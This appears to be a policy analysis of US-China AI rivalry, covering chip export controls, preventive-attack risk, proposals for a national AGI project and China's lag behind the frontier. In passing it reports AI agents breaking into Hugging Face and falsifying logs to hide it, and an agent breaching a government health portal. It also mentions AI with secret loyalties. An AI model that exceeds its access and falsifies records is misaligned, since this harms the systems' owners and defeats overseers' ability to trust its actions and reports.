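*AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) argues for tighter controls without forecasting AGI. In this June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, says AI has brought "personalized warfare". His examples are Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in a single night in 2025, and Ukraine's autonomous drone attacks on strategic aircraft deep inside Russia. He also warns of "personalized state power", in which a government combines voice recordings, biometric scans, locations, purchases and medical records to track or coerce individuals.

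Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, describes more routine military uses in a podcast interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). Project Maven, a Palantir tool, combines data from many sources so that commanders can see a battlefield almost in real time. The United States has used it to help Ukraine. Some Ukrainian drones carry software that recognises a target and steers towards it when jamming cuts off the pilot.

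The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Feith calls Anthropic's Mythos model a warning, and the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that industry and government see it as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Disclosures of software flaws surged after Anthropic shared the model with partners, which supports that opinion. AI agents have also carried out real attacks. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

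Feith does assume that AI progress will continue, since he expects "Mythos-like" moments in biology and argues that scale matters increasingly in frontier AI. But his argument would still hold if AGI arrived in 2045 rather than 2027.

### How much computing power the harms need

Feith considers computing power China's main choke point in AI, but thresholds for data-centre chips do very little to limit some military uses of AI. His two examples of personalised warfare come from Israel and Ukraine, which have only a tiny fraction of the AI computing power of the United States or China. A small attack drone could not carry a data-centre chip, which draws hundreds of watts, so its software has to run on a much weaker chip. Kahl says that when he describes armies finding patterns in their data, he is "not even talking about the most recent generation of AI".

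Surveillance needs more computing power, but still not much by national standards. Suppose a government had a language model read 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words, for each of a billion people. A model with 30 billion weights performs about 60 billion operations per token. An Nvidia H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed can do about 35 billion billion operations a day, so the job would take about 17,000 H100s. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. On these assumptions, reading a billion people's messages would use less than 1 per cent of China's AI computing power. Because other users would want the same chips, the controls could make such a programme more expensive, but they could hardly prevent it.

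The case for controls applies better to cyberattacks. A country that wants its own model like Mythos must train a frontier model, copy one or steal one, and training takes a lot of computing power. Running a few hundred agents takes only a small part of a large data centre, although searching much of the world's software for flaws would take far more. A delay of several months helps even without AGI, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems.

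Theft is a problem for this argument, since a country that steals a model doesn't need to train one. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that computing power would still be the main limit on other countries, because they need it to adapt and run stolen models. He makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. If he is right, chip controls reduce the number of attacks a country can run at once, even when they fail to stop it from getting a dangerous model.

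| Control | Support from present harms | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List and action against smuggling | Strong | Officials can aim at buyers linked to armed forces or security services |
| Protection of models from theft and distillation | Strong | A copied model can be dangerous at once |
| Thresholds for data-centre chips | Moderate | They slow the training and mass use of models for cyberattacks, but do little about drones or surveillance |
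| Limits on remote access | Moderate | Companies can train such models abroad, but governments are unlikely to send secret data there |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | Weak | They affect the supply of chips years later |

Feith's testimony best supports the top row. He says additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the lowest in a decade. In March, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China. Feith cites a Reuters report that the company's buyers included two Chinese universities on the Entity List with close ties to the military. An official who cares only about present harms would want to stop sales like these, whatever happens to AI over the next decade.

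Feith says chipmaking machines "may be the most important export-control issue of all". Controls on these machines take years to have an effect, so it is hard to justify that view by what attackers can do today. He must also assume that AI will keep becoming more useful to armed forces and security services, which is fairly safe but makes his case one about a long rivalry.

Triolo doubts the military argument altogether. In The Cairo Review he writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. He also says there is no evidence that military-linked Chinese firms would consider putting sensitive data in a foreign data centre. He is probably right about data such as police files and battle plans, but a developer can train a model abroad on less sensitive data and bring it home. Brundage cites a Wall Street Journal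 report about Chinese AI companies flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around the controls. A civilian model that is good at finding software flaws would also be useful to an army.

The two camps disagree most directly over chips for inference, or running a trained model. Triolo suggests easing controls on these chips to build confidence with Beijing. For Feith, these would be among the worst controls to ease first, because the harms he describes happen when someone runs a model. He objected to sales of Nvidia's H20 because its fast memory makes it useful for large-scale deployment.

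### How a race could lead to an attack

Triolo and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin concluded in a joint article that neither country can win an AI arms race and that the race already has many losers. In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes two ways the race could turn violent. One government might attack the other's data centres, physically or with software, to stop it from reaching AGI first. Alternatively, Beijing might move against Taiwan because American companies were approaching AGI with chips made there. He also says both governments could steer their chips to one or two companies, making those companies obvious targets.

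Controls could make such an attack more tempting because they reduce China's chance of catching up by ordinary means. China would also lose somewhat less if Taiwan's most advanced factories stopped working, because under the controls it cannot legally buy their best AI chips. It would still lose a great deal, since a war would cut off many other chips and much of its trade.

The RAND and Perry World House volume contains very different forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Brundage predicts a version limited to computer-based work by the end of 2027. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects full AGI 15 to 30 years after 2025. Karl Mueller of RAND does not expect it before the 2030s. He argues that how fast AGI approaches matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. In his account, an AI race leads to war only if someone acquires a motive to attack and deterrence then fails.

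Mueller is mainly concerned with preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival to stop it from becoming stronger. Such an attack could target a laboratory, a chip factory, a power line, a model or a researcher, using anything from missiles to subtle sabotage. Brundage adds the danger of a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene. That danger comes from armed forces adopting AI hastily, so it does not require AGI.

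### Why a false belief is enough

A simple calculation shows why the belief matters more than the truth. Suppose a leader thinks the country would lose 100 units if a rival gained a decisive advantage, that an attack would have a 30 per cent chance of preventing this, and that attacking would lose the country 10 units, including losses from retaliation. If the leader sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival is about to gain the advantage, attacking prevents an expected loss of only 3 units and is not worth it. At 50 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 15 and seems worthwhile. The decision changes at one in three. The leader can act only on an estimate, so this holds even if the real probability is zero.

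Believing that AGI is near raises that estimate and can also make the alternatives seem too slow. A leader who expects AGI next year, rather than in 2045, may feel there is no time to copy the rival's methods, build more chip factories, negotiate or wait for better information. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, when leaders in a desperate position started a disastrous war. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a clearer example of the effect of a false belief, because Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

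The fear can also spread from one government to the other. If Washington hurries because it thinks Beijing is racing, Beijing has a reason to race too, and each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Triolo calls the arms race an apparent "self-fulfilling prophecy" for this reason. This can continue even if neither side is close to AGI.

Kreps defends fast development because she thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. If development were fast and visible to other governments, this period would be shorter and less uncertain. AGI might then help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold.

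Her argument depends on AGI arriving soon. If governments believe it will and it doesn't, they get the fear of a short timeline and the prolonged uncertainty of a long one, which by her own reasoning is probably the worst combination. She also assumes that rivals can see published test results and estimate how much computing power others are using, but a government afraid of losing has good reasons to hide both.

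This supports Mueller's advice that the leading country avoid overselling AGI's military power when its rival feels insecure. Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away did nearly the opposite, since Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to an American lead. Mueller admits that governments have little control over expectations about AGI, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to talk it up and attract investment.

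### Reasons to doubt an attack

None of this makes a large attack likely. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is big and spread out, so a few small strikes would not cripple it, and a large one would risk nuclear retaliation. China might also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy them, which would give it little reason to destroy that work.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, goes further in the same volume, arguing that even superintelligence would probably not let one nuclear power safely conquer another. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously, in an operation that nobody can fully rehearse. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its moves at random. If missile defences became nearly perfect,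 the defender could still smuggle a bomb in by sea. North Korea's population is about 2 per cent of China's, but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion.

If Fearon is right, the belief that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage is mostly wrong, so the United States has much less reason to race and China has less reason to attack. But leaders would have to accept his argument for it to prevent a war. Fearon says his conclusions do not depend much on when AGI arrives, though he grants that shorter timelines could be more destabilising because they raise the risk of "panicked responses".

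Limited sabotage seems more likely than missile strikes. An attacker might expect to stay anonymous, and small attacks are hard to deter because threats of heavy retaliation are not believable, though such attacks could still escalate. A government might also blame a rival for an attack that AI agents carried out on their own, like the one on Hugging Face, and this mistake becomes more likely the more the government expects sabotage.

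### Whether a lead leaves room for caution

Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, reply that a lead makes caution possible. Kahl, who takes a similar view, says in his interview that Huawei's best chip in 2025 was only 60 to 70 per cent as good as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that the controls had kept China from getting the machines and memory it needed to catch up. "So to my mind, that actually gives us time," he says. He thinks competition between governments and between companies has made the race almost impossible to stop, but he sees no need for Washington to speed it up.

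The record before 2026 gives this reply limited support. Brundage writes that companies once held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 the outside testing they reported usually lasted between a few days and a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reserve the right to relax their safeguards if others do. The United States was ahead of China throughout, so the lead did not by itself produce more careful testing. American companies also compete with one another, and controls on China do not reduce that competition.

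Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is evidence that a company can slow down while it has a lead. But the delay came after models had alarmed the people building them. The lead probably made the decision easier to defend, though there is little sign that it was the reason.

However, an American lead large enough to allow a long pause may also frighten Beijing more. Mueller suggests reassuring a rival through openness or shared technology, but notes that both can strengthen the rival's ability to attack. He also warns that a reputation for hostility changes slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions over words. A government that tightens controls while promising restraint will therefore find it hard to convince them.

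Brundage would instead use chip controls to get cooperation. He proposes making access to the newest chips or to large cloud services conditional on a country following agreed safety and security standards, with inspections to check. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply or have its chips switched off remotely. This works only if the United States is willing to sell to a Chinese company that complies, and someone mainly worried about present harm to American security would probably refuse.

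### Talks and controls in autumn 2026

Triolo wrote in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress towards an international system for AI safety and would continue to do so. He pointed out that the United States had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend conferences. Kahl answers that the United States and China can compete while discussing shared dangers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to eradicate smallpox. Neither country wants AI to help terrorists, and he thinks a Communist Party "obsessed with control" does not want AI to escape it.

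The earliest talks supported Triolo's position. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing's representatives rebuked Washington over its "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". Kahl recalls that China offered to discuss AI and strategic stability only if Washington first lifted the controls.

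Yet that November, with the controls still in force, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Kahl says he understands that Xi agreed partly as a favour to a departing president. By May 2026 both governments were alarmed about Mythos and discussing an emergency channel. In September they agreed to create one, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

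November was a harder test. On the 10th, Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). On the 16th, BIS published its remote-access rule, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

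Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi wanted the countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

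So talks and controls can coexist, at least for a few weeks. China did not walk out over a rule that it strongly opposed, and it no longer seems to demand an end to the controls before it will discuss AI. This counts against the strongest version of Triolo's claim. But the meeting was also about trade, and Xi had other reasons to keep Trump friendly. One economist told NDTV that Beijing saw Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls. China could also have retaliated later that month, when its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end.

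The talks may also have affected the controls. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits, and when reporters asked about divisions over China policy, he said he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. An official who supports controls because of present harms could reasonably worry that Washington will give up the controls for a friendlier summit.

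The new agreements have required little of either government so far. McGuire told a panel that the results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is near enough to think it can catch up. Triolo told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Such a warning could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for sabotage, but it would not make either government less afraid that the other will reach AGI first.

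## Proposals for a national AGI project

A national AGI project would lengthen the American lead over China by speeding up American development, while chip controls preserve that lead by slowing China down. Supporters of a project usually expect AGI soon, but they disagree about whether the government should fund, coordinate or run it. Pooling American companies' chips could bring very large training runs forward by about a year. A fully centralised project would probably not be ready if AGI came in 2027, and it would waste more than the other options if AGI came late.

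### What "national project" can mean

In the loosest form of national project, the government funds private laboratories, which stay separate and keep competing. In a public-private consortium, companies combine their chips, researchers and secrets while the government oversees the work. In a state-run programme, the government owns the project and decides who may use the result.

Comparing a national AGI project to the Manhattan Project leaves its intended form unclear. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as contracts with industry. But government contracts can differ greatly in what they let companies keep. Companies that build parts of nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one, as Aschenbrenner points out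 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Boeing, by contrast, used technology from its military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

Other proposals use the idea for different purposes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that companies with security clearances work on the riskiest projects, and that every AI company under US jurisdiction be required to follow the rules for disclosing dangerous research. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research group Forethought, explores a project run jointly by several governments, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. Forethought describes this as work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further.

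### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He says this is mainly a prediction, though he also thinks such a project is the only sane option. He thinks the laboratories are more likely to "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government than to be nationalised. Their relationship with the government would resemble that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with the Pentagon. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

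This prediction depends on his timeline. He expects AI to start widely automating software engineering and other office work in 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030. He thinks officials would respond late and then suddenly, as they did to Covid in 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

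Aschenbrenner thought that a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might convince Washington. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Nvidia faced a scandal over alleged spying, yet the leading AI companies were still separate and competing. Some of the most prominent proposals that autumn were for restraint, including Amodei's speed limit and Casar's ban, neither of which would merge the laboratories. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's account of how Washington would react, but his deadline has not passed.

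### The Review Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the USCC, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which lists this proposal first among its ten key recommendations.

The commissioners proposed measures closer to public funding than to a state-run programme. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Kuiken told Axios that the commissioners had largely left the details to the executive branch.

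The commissioners gave no date for AGI. One of them had told Reuters that China was racing to build it, so the journalist Garrison Lovely read the 793-page report for evidence. He points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report mentions AGI only in the sections that recommend racing towards it.

The commissioners' evidence is about AI in general, and much of it suggests that the United States was comfortably ahead. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, says that the country leads in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and models. It cites an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 67 per cent of the world cloud market, compared with about 8 per cent for China's three largest providers. The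 commissioners argue that the matter is urgent because a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power. They also point to China's heavy spending, including more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014.

This is good evidence of serious competition but not of a need for a crash programme, and the same chapter contains evidence against such a programme. The USCC writes that national security uses of AI probably need only "a fraction" of the infrastructure that the commercial market does. It also quotes researchers who found that most of the Chinese government's investment funds fail to meet their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. An American programme could easily have the same problems.

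Kuiken replies that the United States should always assume that China might surprise it, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that the United States has fallen behind. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but it applies equally well however far ahead the United States is, so it doesn't help Congress decide how extensive those precautions should be.

The commissioners also left the goal unclear. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then add that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely objects that readers can't tell whether AGI has to equal people or beat the best of them. A programme that aimed to equal people could succeed years before one aimed at what is usually called superintelligence.

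The following year's report, USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), gave AI much less space. It has no chapter devoted to AI, and its introduction groups AI with quantum computing among "over-the-horizon technologies" that could help China's armed forces and spies. A March 2026 research paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but focused on a different danger, which is that Chinese factories using open AI models generate industrial data that could give China an advantage less and less dependent on the best chips. If this is right, an American project could reach AGI first and still leave China ahead in using AI in manufacturing, at least for a while.

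### The Genesis Mission

President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, but he did not set out to build AGI. He told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Researchers would use this platform to train models for science and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The priority fields include nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem.

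The Genesis Mission order does not merge AI companies, although they can take part as partners. It also could not provide new money, because only Congress can do that. Its premise, that today's methods can speed up science, does not depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The mission is therefore a national AI project rather than an AGI project, and people are mistaken when they cite it as proof that Washington has adopted the commission's plan.

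### How large a training run could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) write that a government effort could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's training run and 500 times as large as the biggest run as of July 2025. They estimate that this would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend.

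Berg and Ho reach this figure in two ways, one of which starts from a budget. The Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 per cent of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and NASA at the peak of Apollo took 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. They assume the government spends the Apollo share for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware. They also assume that chip performance per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year and that the chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed during a 100-day run. This gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

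Their other method pools chips that companies would buy anyway. They extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and assume that one project gets almost all of the hardware. That project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations.

Such a cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Even a 3-gigawatt power plant would normally take about five years to build, but energy companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho think the government could concentrate this supply in one place and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to speed up the work.

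The estimates assume ample money and political support, and they do not predict that the project will happen. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and buying on this scale could drive up prices. Developers usually run a series of smaller experiments before a much larger training run, and money can only partly shorten that process. Even if everything went to plan, a model trained with 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, might not be AGI.

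### Whether a government can outspend the companies

The budget method already looks dated, because no national project started spending in 2025 and companies have spent so much since. Nvidia's revenue reached $96 billion in the quarter to July 2026. At that rate, an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would buy less than eight months of Nvidia's output. Congress would probably have to commit a larger share of the economy than it did to the moon landings just to match what private buyers around the world were spending.

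Supporters can reply that a national project does not need to outspend the companies if it can combine their computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this gain amounts to roughly one year of progress. That could matter a great deal if a lead of months is decisive, but the government can pool the companies' computing power only once.

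The gain might also shrink later. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and the revenue helps them buy more chips. If the project took over those chips, the companies would lose that revenue, and investors who feared another takeover might stop funding new data centres. A consortium could therefore have more computing power than any company in its first year, but by its fifth year have less than the companies would have had without the project. Paying for security or speeding up permits for power stations would avoid this problem but would speed up development less.

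### Whether a project would invite sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a state-led race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that China would try to stop the United States from openly seeking permanent dominance over it. Chinese agents could sabotage training runs, and in the worst case China could bomb the data centres. The result would be a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country holds back from a bid for superintelligence because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

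Announcing a government race to AGI could be dangerous even if the project had no chance of success, because it would give rivals a reason to fear it. One could argue that secrecy is already impossible, since satellites could easily spot a cluster that uses more power than New York City, whoever owned it. But a rival that sees a private data centre may think it is for chatbots.

Aschenbrenner expects the same threat, sabotage or outright attack, but draws the opposite conclusion: he thinks only the government could protect the data centres. An attack on a government site might also bring heavier retaliation than one on a company, which would give China a reason to hesitate. But Mueller doubted that a small attack could cripple American AI, partly because the industry is so spread out. Moving its best researchers and chips to one site would remove much of that protection. The objection is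 therefore strong against a single, publicly announced project but fairly weak against grants to several companies, which would be much less visible to China and leave the industry more spread out.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several on security, racing and concentrated power. It tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power. It also warns against being very confident that centralising would be good.

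Security is the best argument for a single project. Aschenbrenner thinks that private companies probably cannot withstand all-out Chinese espionage, and that AGI will need strict vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure rooms to protect it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Forethought agrees that, other things being equal, one project would be easier to protect, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more government help. But China would probably attack it harder and earlier. The government could also protect several companies, or make them meet the same standard at their own expense. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the highest level of protection can work for several companies at once, which Forethought lists as one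 of the main points on which it could be wrong.

The effect on caution is harder to predict. Aschenbrenner wants to use part of the American lead to work on safety, but rival companies cannot easily do this unless they all slow down together. A single project would remove that problem. Forethought replies that regulation could also restrain the companies, and that competition has some safety benefits, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

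A larger lead over China would give a single project more time to pause, but China might centralise its own efforts in response. Politicians who had justified the project as a race would also find a pause harder to defend. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when safety test results are unclear and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model. He is confident that a government would handle this better than a start-up, but not that it would handle it well.

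Both Aschenbrenner and Forethought fear that someone could use advanced AI to seize power. Aschenbrenner worries most about company heads, who he thinks could gain the power to overthrow the US government, and he trusts the state to be restrained by the constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders. Forethought worries that a single project would work closely with the president and leave few independent experts able to detect AI systems with secret loyalties. Congress could require outside oversight or make the project share its models, but a powerful project could later ignore those rules. Aschenbrenner's argument is convincing against unsupervised laboratories but much less so against several companies under strong public supervision, which both courts and competitors could restrain.

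He also argues that the choice hardly matters because some kind of government project is inevitable. A reader who replied to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* supports him by comparing AI training to uranium enrichment, which is the difficult step in making a bomb and can be monitored by others. The reader thinks AI's enormous training clusters are a similar choke point, whereas electricity and the internet had none. But a choke point makes government control easier without making a merger necessary. Forethought points out that rising training costs lead to fewer projects, not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can each build it and still profit. The government can also be heavily involved through contracts, without a merger.

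### If the forecast is wrong

| Form of project | If AGI comes fifteen years later than assumed | If AGI comes before the project is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for private laboratories | Wasted subsidies, which Congress can cut | Companies carry on, but the government has little control over the result |
| Public-private consortium | Fifteen years of weaker competition | Companies have to merge staff and systems during the breakthrough |
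| State-run programme | The greatest waste, and a lasting concentration of power | The breakthrough happens at a company while the state's site is half built |
| Genesis Mission | Very little, since scientists can use the tools anyway | Very little, but the platform also does little to control AGI |

Buying chips too early is especially wasteful. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 30 per cent a year, as Berg and Ho assume for the near future, a dollar will buy about 50 times as much after fifteen years. They write off chips over four years, so the project would have to replace its hardware three times while it waited. An Apollo-sized budget would total about $3.7 trillion over the fifteen years. Power stations would keep more of their value because other industries could use them.

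A long wait for AGI would also suggest that the project had chosen the wrong method. Separate companies can try different approaches, and some will probably abandon one that has stopped working. Changing methods would be harder in a single project with thousands of staff and a fixed design, especially if its researchers worked in secret and outsiders could not point out the mistake. Under a consortium, the companies might keep some independent research going, but they would have less reason to pursue approaches that compete with their joint project.

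A national project could also start too late if AGI arrives early. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, and the Manhattan Project took more than two years to go from Einstein's letter to a full-scale effort. A project that Congress had not approved by November 2026 would probably miss a breakthrough in 2027. Aschenbrenner himself says that the government would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories, brief officials and build a working merged organisation, and that stepping in at the very end would be far more chaotic.

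Better security, vetted staff and emergency plans would help much sooner, and they would protect valuable models even if AGI took until the 2040s. Forethought also suggests keeping several projects but requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Congress could probably set up such a body faster than it could merge the laboratories, and closing it would be easier than breaking up a national project.

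## How far behind China is, and whether it is racing

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a national AGI project because it believed China was racing to build AGI, and Amodei wants tighter chip controls because he believes China is close behind. Most measurements support Amodei's belief. China's best models trail American ones by roughly half a year, and copying probably explains a good part of why the gap is so small. The evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI is much weaker. Its national plans put AI adoption first, and in 2026 it held up hundreds of thousands of American chips that a government racing to AGI would have wanted.

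### Months behind

A lag in months is the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first equally good American model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. It is much less certain because it is a forecast, but it matters more for judging how long an American lead will last.

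Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, nearly the same as the 144.9 of OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out seven and a half months earlier. DeepSeek's score has a margin of error of about three points, and the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so a single comparison could easily be wrong by two months or more and is less reliable than the average.

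Other analysts report a much smaller gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls it "effectively closed" because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 5 per cent below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released ten days later, yet it was more than seven months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months and argues from this that the United States cannot keep a lead by denying China chips.

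*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The institute also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than an American model that had not been at the frontier.

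AISI concludes that open models lag the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warns against applying this result to other skills. It also says the result does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. The lag measures how long ago frontier models were as capable as open models are now, so a Chinese model can be four months behind and still need far longer to reach the current frontier.

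The Chinese company Moonshot claims that its newer Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models. The British and American governments tested it together, and McGuire says in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that they found it closer to six months behind in cyber skills. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it still beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive operations without refusing.

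All these comparisons use release dates, which probably understate the American lead. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is two months longer as a result. But Epoch AI found a four-month lag for open models in 2026, and some of the best open models were Chinese, so China may have been less than seven months behind for part of that year.

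By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. A recent change in the index's method had lowered Chinese scores slightly.

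### What copying is worth

Chinese companies have used distillation on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate that, according to Anthropic, three of them had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. American companies treat this as a breach of their terms of service. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also correctly calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique", since American developers distil their own models.

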